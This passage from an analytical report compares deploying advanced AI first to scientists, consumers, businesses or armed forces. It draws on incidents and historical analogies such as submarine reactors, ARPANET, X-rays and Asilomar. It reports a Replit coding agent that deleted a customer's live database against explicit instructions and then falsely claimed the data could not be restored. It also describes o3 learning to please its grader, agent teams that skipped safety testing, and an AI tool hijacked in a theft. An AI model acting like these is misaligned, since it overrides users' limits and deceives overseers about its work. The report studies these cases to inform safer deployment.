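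Kirgis and colleagues also list an experiment that automated a piece of alignment research. AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its supervisor, and they did better than a limited human baseline. People may need such methods if they ever have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. But the experiment scored the agents on the strong model's performance, and a developer could use the same methods to build a better product.

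Capability research has another advantage because its results are easier to score. A benchmark can show within hours whether a new training method has improved a model's score. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a model would still behave well if it had power and no one was watching. AI systems are best at tasks that can be scored automatically, and METR's estimate for Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks. Without deliberate steering, automating AI research will therefore probably speed up capability more than alignment.

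Forethought proposes writing better tests for the neglected work. That should help, but a flawed test could do harm. Training made OpenAI's o3 increasingly sensitive to what it believed its grader rewarded, so an alignment test used in training might produce models that pass it without being aligned. Computing power is easier to direct, because a developer can count the chips it gives to alignment research, even if it can't stop some of the results from helping its products.

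### The main fields compared

The ratings below are rough judgements from the evidence so far. The first row is about a narrow tool, and the other rows are about giving scientists a strong general model.

| Field | Speed-up of danger | Speed-up of protection | Ease of checking results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure prediction | Small | Moderate, through drugs and vaccines | Good, but laboratory tests take time |
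| Planning biology experiments | Large | Large in the laboratory, slower outside it | Moderate, and slow |
| Biodefence, such as pathogen monitoring | Small to moderate | Large if institutions adopt it | Good for detection, poor for rare events |
| Software security | Large | Large where people install fixes | Good, because testers can rerun an attack |
| Mathematics | Small, except in codebreaking | Small, except in codebreaking | Very good when a computer can check the proof |
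| Forecasting | Small | Uncertain, possibly large | Good after the event, poor for distant events |
| Alignment research | Moderate, through better AI | Large if the results are right | Poor, except on narrow measures |
| AI capability research | Very large, in many fields | Indirect | Good for scores, poor for side effects |

Biodefence and forecasting look like the best places to start, because they offer a good deal of protection and add little danger. Both still carry some risk. A system that screens DNA orders has to recognise dangerous sequences, so its developers must keep that information secure. A good forecasting system could also help a general plan an attack.

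Mathematical results are the easiest to check, but most work in mathematics does little to raise or lower AI risk. Starting there would be a safe way to learn how scientists work with a new model, but it would reveal little about how the model behaves when nobody can verify its answers.

Planning biology experiments needs the most care among the outside sciences, because vaccines take so much longer to reach people than software fixes do.

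Alignment researchers should get early access even though their work can also advance capabilities, because capability research will go ahead anyway and alignment would otherwise fall further behind. The case is strongest for outside researchers, who have less reason than a developer's staff to turn results into products and are freer to publish findings that embarrass the developer.

Capability research has the weakest case for early access, but in practice it gets access first. In 2026, biologists waited up to 12 weeks after Fable 5's launch for access to a version of Mythos 5 without biology safeguards. Anthropic's own researchers had been using a Mythos-class model since at least February.

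## What changes if businesses or armed forces come first?

Businesses and armed forces can both pay well for advanced AI and keep quiet about its failures. If businesses came first, they would probably discover costly faults in their own systems quickly, but outsiders would learn of them much less reliably. Putting armed forces first looks riskier, because they keep more secrets, can rarely test a system in realistic conditions before a crisis, and can kill people by mistake.

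### What businesses notice

A firm that hands work to an AI system can usually see what a mistake costs, because it has accounts and logs, and customers who lose money tend to complain. In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a reduced fare after he had flown. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took it to a tribunal in British Columbia, which awarded him about C$812 in February 2024.

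Firms are worse at noticing faults that save them money. An agent that rejected valid insurance claims would make the insurer's accounts look better, and the claimants might never learn that an AI system had made the decision.

When a firm does recognise a failure, its contracts may stop it from telling others, since firms often promise confidentiality to their clients and suppliers. Some firms also buy AI services with zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their prompts or the model's replies. This protects trade secrets and medical records, but it prevents the developer from searching old conversations for a fault, the way OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations to estimate how many users were discussing suicide. If one customer reports that an agent did something strange, the developer can't check whether it did the same for other customers.

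Anthropic's planned monitoring on customers' own computers should help with misuse, which has recognisable signs. It may help less with misalignment, because an automated monitor is most likely to find the kinds of fault its designers thought of.

### A deleted database

One of the best-documented cases of a coding agent damaging a company's live data became public because the customer posted about it. Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders. In July 2025 he was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform, and had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and was able to restore it.

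Lemkin described all this on X, where he had a large following. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and announced that Replit would automatically separate customers' test databases from their live ones. A single complaint had led to a repair that protected other customers too. But Lemkin was his own boss and free to complain in public. A bank employee might have told only a manager, who might have restored a backup without telling anyone else.

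Insurers could collect some of these private reports, because a firm that wants compensation has to describe its loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains why this rarely works yet. Most cover for agents' mistakes is "silent", meaning it falls under policies for cyberattacks or professional errors that don't mention AI, so insurers have neither priced nor measured the risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

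Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their records in an incident database, and governments to require firms to disclose severe incidents. They also suggest that insurers ask for a technical investigation before settling a major claim. Several of them work for insurers or for a company that underwrites AI risk, so they would gain from a larger market, but the proposal suits business well because business losses can be measured in money.

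The same researchers report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A fault in one model could therefore affect thousands of firms at once. The fault would also be easier to notice if those firms shared what they found, and a single repair could reach all of them.

### Teams of agents check less

Firms that automate a large job may divide it among several agents, much as they would among staff. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent running on the same model.

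In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. They couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445.

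The team had a manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. In a second task, where the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap for the same model was only 3 points.

| Model | Sepsis task: team's safety score compared with one agent's | News task |
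|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

A firm can't tell from tests of one agent how a team of agents will behave, and a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on the next.

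Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. The coders kept to their own parts. Compared with the single agent, the teams less often tested the whole program on real data, less often discovered that it was missing sick patients, and less often tried to fix it when they did. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

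The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This restored safety to roughly the single agent's level in nearly every case, although Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the news task. The specification seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since it did not make them test more. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some of the models.

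All the models were Anthropic's, and the tasks forced a choice between safety and money. Teams with lower safety scores had usually saved more money, so some managers might have preferred their programs. This makes the result more worrying for business automation, because a company would see the savings in its accounts long before anyone counted the missed patients. Laboratories that divide research among agents could have the same problem.

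### When the company's own AI tool is the way in

Business customers are easier to vet than consumers. They have registered names, bank accounts and often lawyers, and a developer can cut off a firm whose staff misuse a model. However, an attacker can take over an AI tool that a legitimate firm is using.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal pointed out in The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance. Segal considered this the only new part of the attack, since the other steps needed no AI.

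Vetting the developer's customers would have done little to prevent the theft, because Binance was the customer. An AI tool needs access to a company's systems to help the company's staff, and whoever takes over the tool can use that access. The danger from business deployment therefore depends less on how many people can use a model than on what each tool is allowed to do without human approval. The theft is only one case, and attackers who had prepared for months might have found another way in.

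Launching to businesses first would probably have started a less public race than ChatGPT did, but still a well-funded one. Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. Firms have more reason to be cautious than most consumers, because they can lose money, customers or a lawsuit. In one survey the researchers cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. This caution may slow adoption, but it does less to slow developers, who compete to convince businesses that the next model will be more reliable.

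### Danzig's warning about military haste

Armed forces have an additional reason to hurry because they fear that an enemy will deploy a new technology first. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, examined this danger in *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. States pursue better military technology to make themselves safer, but the newest systems are complex and secret, and few people have experience using them, so some will fail in ways nobody foresaw. When one state rushes a system into service, its rivals feel they must do the same, and the chance of an accident rises for everyone.

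Danzig argued that a pathogen, a computer virus or an AI system that one state accidentally releases can become every other state's problem, so a country could win the race and still be less safe. He doubted that keeping a person in charge of each decision would be enough, because that person relies on machines for information and may have very little time. He wanted rival states to plan for accidents together and agree on ways to report them.

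Secret weapons can spread, as happened with EternalBlue, a hacking tool built by the US National Security Agency (NSA). A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. A month later, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used it to spread a malicious program called WannaCry. The program disrupted hospitals across England, though the NSA had not intended to harm them.

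We cannot tell from Danzig's argument how much haste raises the accident rate, but the race models support his reasoning. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, competitors take fewer precautions the more they fear a rival's success, and few competitors fear this more than hostile states do.

One argument for putting armed forces first is that they test equipment strictly and have clear chains of command. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required realistic testing of autonomous weapons and senior approval for some kinds. A commander can also order every unit to stop using a faulty system, which nobody can do with consumers.

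The US Navy's submarines are good evidence for this reply. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy introduced a strict certification programme called SUBSAFE and has never lost a submarine certified under it. But submarines dive constantly in peacetime, so their crews and engineers get plenty of realistic practice. Air-defence crews may wait years for a real attack, and no exercise fully reproduces an enemy who is trying to deceive them.

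### The Patriot accidents of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, identified several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, and nobody had adapted them to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery was operating alone because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the soldiers could not check their information against anyone else's. They had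 been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

Ten days after the Tornado's loss, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time no person decided to fire. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic mode and the missiles launched by themselves once the crew had followed an order to make the launchers ready. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control. The board also noted that the equipment for telling friend from enemy had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

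Strict testing and a clear chain of command were therefore not enough to prevent these accidents. The exercises had revealed part of the problem, but the army went to war without a good fix. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado had little information beyond what the computer gave them, and the crew in the second accident did not choose to fire.

We know this much about the Tornado partly because the victims came from an allied country, which held its own inquiry and published the results. An accident that harmed only the army responsible, or an enemy, might have stayed secret for much longer.

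Patriot's software followed fixed criteria that investigators could read and criticise. A general model has no such criteria, so its mistakes would be harder to investigate. Stix and colleagues add that solving alignment would not remove the danger, because an AI system with no unintended goal can still malfunction. In a weapon or an early-warning system, an ordinary malfunction can start a battle.

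### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is partly about who decides whether a model is reliable enough for such work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude with fewer restrictions than the commercial one, since March 2025. Its terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses".

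Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave partly technical reasons. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also believed that existing laws did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible.

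On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created with sabotage by adversaries in mind, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the two threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

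Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

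The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin said the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties.

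On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in a case concerning a 2018 law on federal supply chain security (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority thought Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

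The Pentagon's supporters think a supplier should not keep this kind of control. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. This concern is reasonable because a commander needs to know in advance whether a system will work.

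A different argument came up at the appeals court's hearing in May, where Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason for caution about Claude, but it applies equally to the models that replaced it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Both rulings stand for now.

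### Can a developer set terms for an army?

Anthropic had almost no way to enforce its two limits except the contract. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene. It also couldn't change a model or shut it down after delivery. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new model before use, which is a real safeguard. But if soldiers later saw Claude pursue something they hadn't intended, Anthropic wouldn't know unless someone told it.

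The Pentagon's dependence on Claude delayed its break with Anthropic but did not prevent it. In March, the department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 11 September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described the move as still under way. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department finished more than a month late. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to sort and analyse intelligence.

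The Pentagon meanwhile expanded its work with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Hegseth had told officials in January to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's refusal therefore affected which company's models the Pentagon used, but probably had little effect on what it could do with AI. A single developer can set terms only while the customer has no good alternative. Several developers could do more if they all insisted on the same limits, and legislators could make those limits binding on everyone.

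Anthropic could afford to refuse because its main Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, was a small fraction of its total sales. A developer that had so far sold its most advanced models only to armed forces would have had far less freedom to refuse. This is an argument for having civilian customers before military ones.

A very capable new model can restore some of its developer's bargaining power. In April, while the ban was in force, White House officials were discussing Mythos Preview with Anthropic, and news reports cited in the California order said the NSA had begun to use it. But this also shows that a government may readily set aside a declared security risk when it wants a new capability, which is close to what Danzig feared.

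The dispute also complicates the claim that vetting users reduces misuse. Armed forces screen their staff thoroughly, so a fraudster or a terrorist is unlikely to get in. But screening doesn't protect against misuse if the government itself orders staff to use AI for mass surveillance.

### The four first uses compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far. They assume that one group gets a strong general model months before everyone else, and that "science" means scientists who don't work for the developer.

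| First use | Feedback on misalignment | Visibility of incidents | Race dynamics | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Science** | Moderate: scientists check carefully, but there are few of them and experiments are slow | Moderate: academics can publish what they see, while companies have reasons not to | Moderate: published results impress rivals, but the market is small | Low for fraud, uncertain for weapons: users are few, but some need dangerous abilities |
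| **Consumer products** | Fast for obvious faults, poor for hidden ones: the model gets billions of sessions but little expert checking | High: anyone can post a conversation, though databases miss most harms | Strong: a popular product threatens rivals and attracts investors | High for fraud and propaganda, lower for weapons: anyone can sign up, but safeguards block the most dangerous requests |
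| **Business automation** | Fast for costly faults, slow for profitable ones: firms watch their accounts | Low to moderate: customers complain and sue, but contracts keep much private | Strong: sales pay for larger models, though fear of losses slows some buyers | Moderate: developers know their customers, but attackers can hijack a tool that has wide access |
| **Defence** | Slow: real combat is rare, and the developer may see none of the use | Very low: secrecy hides most failures unless an ally or a victim investigates | Very strong: states fear defeat more than companies fear losing sales | Few unauthorised users, but potentially severe harm: states can misuse AI themselves, and secret weapons can leak |

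## Did the order of first use matter for earlier technologies?

First users have sometimes shaped a technology for decades. Most nuclear power stations use a type of reactor that the US Navy developed for submarines, and the internet still has weaknesses from the time when most of its users were researchers who trusted one another. With X-rays and recombinant DNA, the order of use seems to have mattered less than how people responded to early warnings.

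### Reactors from submarines

The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. It had a light-water reactor, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened less than three years later with the same type of reactor. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran both the Navy's programme and the Shippingport project.

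Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that light water reactors dominate nuclear power, even though people considered other designs better, largely because the Navy chose them early and spent heavily on them. By the time utilities wanted reactors, manufacturers already knew how to build this kind. Each order gave them more experience, which made the next reactor cheaper and less risky, and rival designs never got enough orders to catch up, a result economists call lock-in.

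For example, suppose the first reactor of design A costs 100, the first of design B costs 80, and each doubling of the number built cuts a design's price by 20%. B is the better design, but a navy has already bought eight reactors of design A.

| Next order | Price if every new buyer chooses A | Price if every new buyer chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 49 | 80 |
| 4th | 45 | 51 |
| 8th | 41 | 41 |
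| 16th | 36 | 33 |

The first seven buyers of B would together pay about 70 more than if they had all bought A. Every buyer after the eighth would save money, but no utility wants to be the first to buy B.

Whether the world got stuck with a worse reactor is disputed. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that an early choice can have lasting effects without doing harm, or can turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They think a market has failed only if people could have avoided the mistake with what they knew at the time, which they consider very hard to prove.

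It is hard to prove for reactors too. The Navy tried a sodium-cooled reactor in another submarine, the *Seawolf*. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says this reactor had better characteristics on paper but was less reliable. Breakthrough Journal's *Five Pro-Nuclear But Myths*, though it favours new designs, says that sodium leaked and caught fire in early reactors. In 2021 the Union of Concerned Scientists judged sodium-cooled, gas-cooled and molten-salt designs no better than light water, and in some respects significantly worse (*Report Finds That ‘Advanced’ Nuclear Reactor Designs Are No Better Than Current Reactors*). The Navy's choice probably had a large influence on which reactor became standard, but it may not have made nuclear power worse.

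Being used first also did not guarantee that a technology would dominate. Governments built their earliest large reactors to make plutonium for bombs, and several countries chose gas-cooled or heavy-water designs because operators could refuel them without shutting them down. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. A design that started later but had more funding overtook them.

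Individual officials mattered as well. In Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, a former employee of the Los Alamos reactor division blames Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover, for narrowing the government's civil reactor programme to the liquid-metal fast breeder. If that is right, the breeder failed to displace light-water reactors despite years of government support.

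With AI, lock-in is more likely in the things around a model, such as regulation, than in the model itself. A power reactor can run for 60 years and does one job, whereas a developer can retrain an AI model in months and a customer can switch the same model from recipes to chemistry overnight. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. Regulation can be harder to change. American safety rules developed alongside light-water reactors, which made other reactors harder to license, and AI laws already fit released products better than models that developers use only internally.

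Lock-in can also wear off. Breakthrough Journal reports that the only reactors now under construction in the United States are small advanced designs. One of them, in Wyoming, is cooled by sodium, which the Navy gave up on almost 70 years ago.

### A network for people who trusted each other

The internet's predecessor, ARPANET, began in 1969 as a US Defense Department experiment that linked universities and research contractors. Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) quotes Alex McKenzie, one of the engineers, as saying they thought they were building a prototype. They expected somebody to learn from their mistakes and build a better one, but nobody did.

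At a seminar in January 1972, the computer scientist Peter Denning wanted ARPANET to identify the sender of each message. Most people in the room opposed this because they thought users had a right to be anonymous. Xconomy also quotes the engineer David Walden as saying that anyone who misbehaved at one of the sites would have been fired. That was a reasonable defence for a network that had only 37 nodes in 1973.

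The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that this story is incomplete. The Defense Department started designing an encryption system for its own users in 1973 and had it working by 1976. Keyed In, a newsletter, describes devices that encrypted sensitive messages before they reached the network's main computers, so that defence users could share ARPANET with everyone else. People knew how to make the network more secure, but this work did not reach the civilian internet in time to shape it. The historian Janet Abbate stresses politics. The telephone company AT&T forbade customers to attach their own equipment, while the internet's designers wanted to allow it. If banks had been the first users, the internet might have been safer, but it might also have been much less open to new uses.

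On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. The US General Accounting Office's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (GAO, 1989) describes its four methods. Morris's program exploited flaws in a mail program and in a program for looking up users, guessed passwords, and used "trusted hosts", an intended feature that let people move between listed computers without typing a password. Researchers had wanted this convenience, and some sites kept it even though they knew it made break-ins easier.

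The worm slowed computers by filling them with copies of itself, but it destroyed no files. Newspapers reported that it had infected about 6,000 machines. Somebody had reached that figure by taking an estimate that 10% of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computers were infected and applying the same rate to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users estimated that the worm had infected 1,000 to 3,000 machines and cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

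The response to the worm is good evidence that expert users are valuable. University specialists found both software flaws within a day and posted fixes by late Thursday night. Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, although Spafford says in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the disruption lasted many days. Government staff played only a small part in the response.

But the same community had made it easy for the worm to spread. GAO found that many of the people who managed research computers did so part-time, alongside their own research, and often cared little about security. In an earlier study, researchers had guessed up to 30% of passwords by trying the account name and a couple of variations. More than a month after the attack, several suppliers still had not sent out fixes. The internet had grown from about 200 listed computers in 1982 to more than 60,000 by early 1989,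 and no organisation was in charge of its security.

Denning thinks caller ID would have prevented many later attacks. It would probably have done little against this worm, which often arrived from a colleague's computer. Vetting would have done no better, because Morris was a legitimate member of the research community.

Deploying AI in science first could cause a similar problem. Scientists who trust their colleagues might give AI agents wide access to shared data and equipment, and software companies might later sell products with the same settings to the public. The comparison fails for a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can change it for everyone at once. In 1988, each site had to install its own repairs. The comparison is closer for models that people can download and for the software that connects agents to other systems, because nobody can update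 every copy.

### X-rays in the shoe shop

Scientists had almost no head start with X-rays. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in November 1895, and doctors and showmen were using them within weeks. By 1896, members of the public could pay to see the bones in their own hands.

Doctors and experimenters were the first to recognise the danger of X-rays, because they were getting the largest doses. They reported burns and hair loss in 1896. Clarence Dally, who tested X-ray equipment for Thomas Edison, died of cancer in 1904. Hospitals gradually adopted shielding, and later limits on doses.

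Shops still used X-rays despite this knowledge. ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)* describes a machine that let customers see their feet inside new shoes. Customers usually stood for 20 seconds almost directly on the X-ray tube, separated from it by one millimetre of aluminium. A doctor patented the machine, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Better Feet Through Radiation*. The historians Duffin and Hayter (2000) concluded in *Baring the Sole* that it was really an elaborate advertisement for shoes.

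The table's dates for the shoe-fitting machines come partly from Lawrence (2008), The Henry Ford's *Shoe-fitting Fluoroscope, circa 1936*, and the Museum of Quackery's *Shoe Fitting X-Ray Device*.

| Event | Year | Years after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Users report X-ray burns | 1896 | 1 |
| Edison's assistant dies | 1904 | 9 |
| Inventors develop the shoe-fitting machine | 1919 | 24 |
| A medical journal describes the machine as a radiation hazard | 1950 | 55 |
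| Pennsylvania becomes the first US state to ban it | 1957 | 62 |
| 33 states have banned it | 1970 | 75 |
| A West Virginia shop is still using one, illegally | 1981 | 86 |

Medical and scientific users recognised the harm of X-rays more than half a century before any state banned the shoe-fitting machine. One reason for the delay is that customers received small doses. Any cancer would have appeared years later, when nobody would have linked it to the machine. Shop assistants probably ran a greater risk because they stood near the machine every day. Nobody tracked the customers' health, so the number harmed is unknown.

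Experts also missed harm to people unlike themselves. Doctors knew that large doses of X-rays burned skin, but they still X-rayed pregnant women. In 1956 the British epidemiologist Alice Stewart reported that children whose mothers had been X-rayed during pregnancy were more likely to die of cancer. She found this by comparing the histories of many families, which a doctor treating one patient at a time could not do.

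People who knew radium was dangerous did not always warn those at risk. From 1917, an American company had young women paint watch dials with luminous radium paint and taught them to shape their brushes to a point with their lips. The company's chemists worked behind protective screens. By 1924, doctors and dentists were seeing diseased jaws among the painters, and in 1925 a pathologist, Harrison Martland, linked the disease to radium. Rich consumers also drank radium. One of them, the businessman Eben Byers, took about 1,400 bottles of a radium tonic and died in 1932. His case got far more attention from regulators than the dial painters' cases had.

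Like shoe-fitting X-ray machines, AI chatbots have had dangers that came from how the public used them, as when people turned to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But faults in a chatbot can be easier to trace and fix. Radiation harms people slowly and leaves no record of its cause, and state inspectors had to find each shoe-fitting machine. An AI developer can search millions of saved conversations for a fault and repair the model in a day.

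### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some of the inventors of this technique, called recombinant DNA, feared they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg, David Baltimore and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere not to begin two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards. One would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria.

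Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that 134 scientists, a few lawyers and 18 reporters met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The scientists agreed to replace the pause with rules that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. Encyclopedia.com's *Asilomar Conference* reports that these rules became the model for National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines.

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 combined two kinds of protection:

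- **Physical containment** had four levels. The lowest, P1, required little more than ordinary good practice. The highest, P4, required airlocks, sealed cabinets and showers on the way out.
- **Biological containment** meant using weakened bacteria. For the middle of three levels, tests had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the new DNA alive outside laboratory conditions.

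The guidelines also banned the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning genes for powerful toxins.

Scientists used this time to breed a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Specialists also reviewed whether the ordinary laboratory strain could turn into an epidemic germ, and thought it very unlikely. At a P4 laboratory in Maryland, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria infected the mice far less easily than the virus itself did. NIH relaxed its rules in January 1979, and a year later it allowed most work with the laboratory strain at the lowest level of containment. From late 1982, diabetics could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

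Nobody has traced an epidemic to this research. That could mean the rules worked or the danger was never very great, and the mouse experiments make the second more likely. Critics of the conference say a small group of scientists wrote rules for themselves, largely to avoid stricter laws, and left out deliberate misuse and ethics. Supporters point out that the scientists voluntarily stopped work before anyone was hurt.

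Asilomar is the best precedent for keeping a technology in laboratories for a while, but copying it for AI would be difficult. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) noted that the technique had no practical application yet, so a pause cost nobody any sales. A weakened bacterium also stays weak if it escapes, while a thief who steals an AI model can run it without the developer's classifiers. Researchers can test in mice whether a bacterium causes disease, but they have no equally simple test of whether a general model is safe.

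Anthropic and its partners used the weeks before Fable 5's release to build safeguards and repair software. Containment is much less useful if nobody uses the time for such work.

### Why famous cases can mislead

These four histories are famous partly because the early choices seem to have had large effects. Technologies whose first users had no lasting effect attract fewer historians, so relying on well-known cases probably overstates how much order matters. Each history also happened only once, so there is no way to observe what would have followed if a power company had been the first buyer of reactors in the 1950s, or if a bank had run ARPANET in the 1970s.

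The US armed forces developed the satellite navigation system GPS for their own use, and for years they deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. When the government removed this restriction in May 2000, typical errors immediately fell from as much as 100 metres to 10 or 20, and civilians did not have to replace their receivers. Anthropic similarly offers one model with two sets of safeguards. But GPS provides only location and time, while removing the restrictions on a general model could give its users many new abilities at once, including dangerous ones.

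The older technologies also reached new users much more slowly than AI does. The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5, but X-rays had been in hospitals for over 20 years before the shoe-fitting machine appeared, and more than seven years passed between the Asilomar conference and the approval of the first insulin from modified bacteria.

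## Could anyone make science come first and keep it first?

A developer or a government could give scientists access first, but would struggle to preserve that lead for more than about a year. Rivals can release similar models, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) catch up, and the price of any given ability falls quickly. In June 2026 the US government did block public access to a general model, but only for 19 days and for security reasons.

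### Developers, alone and together

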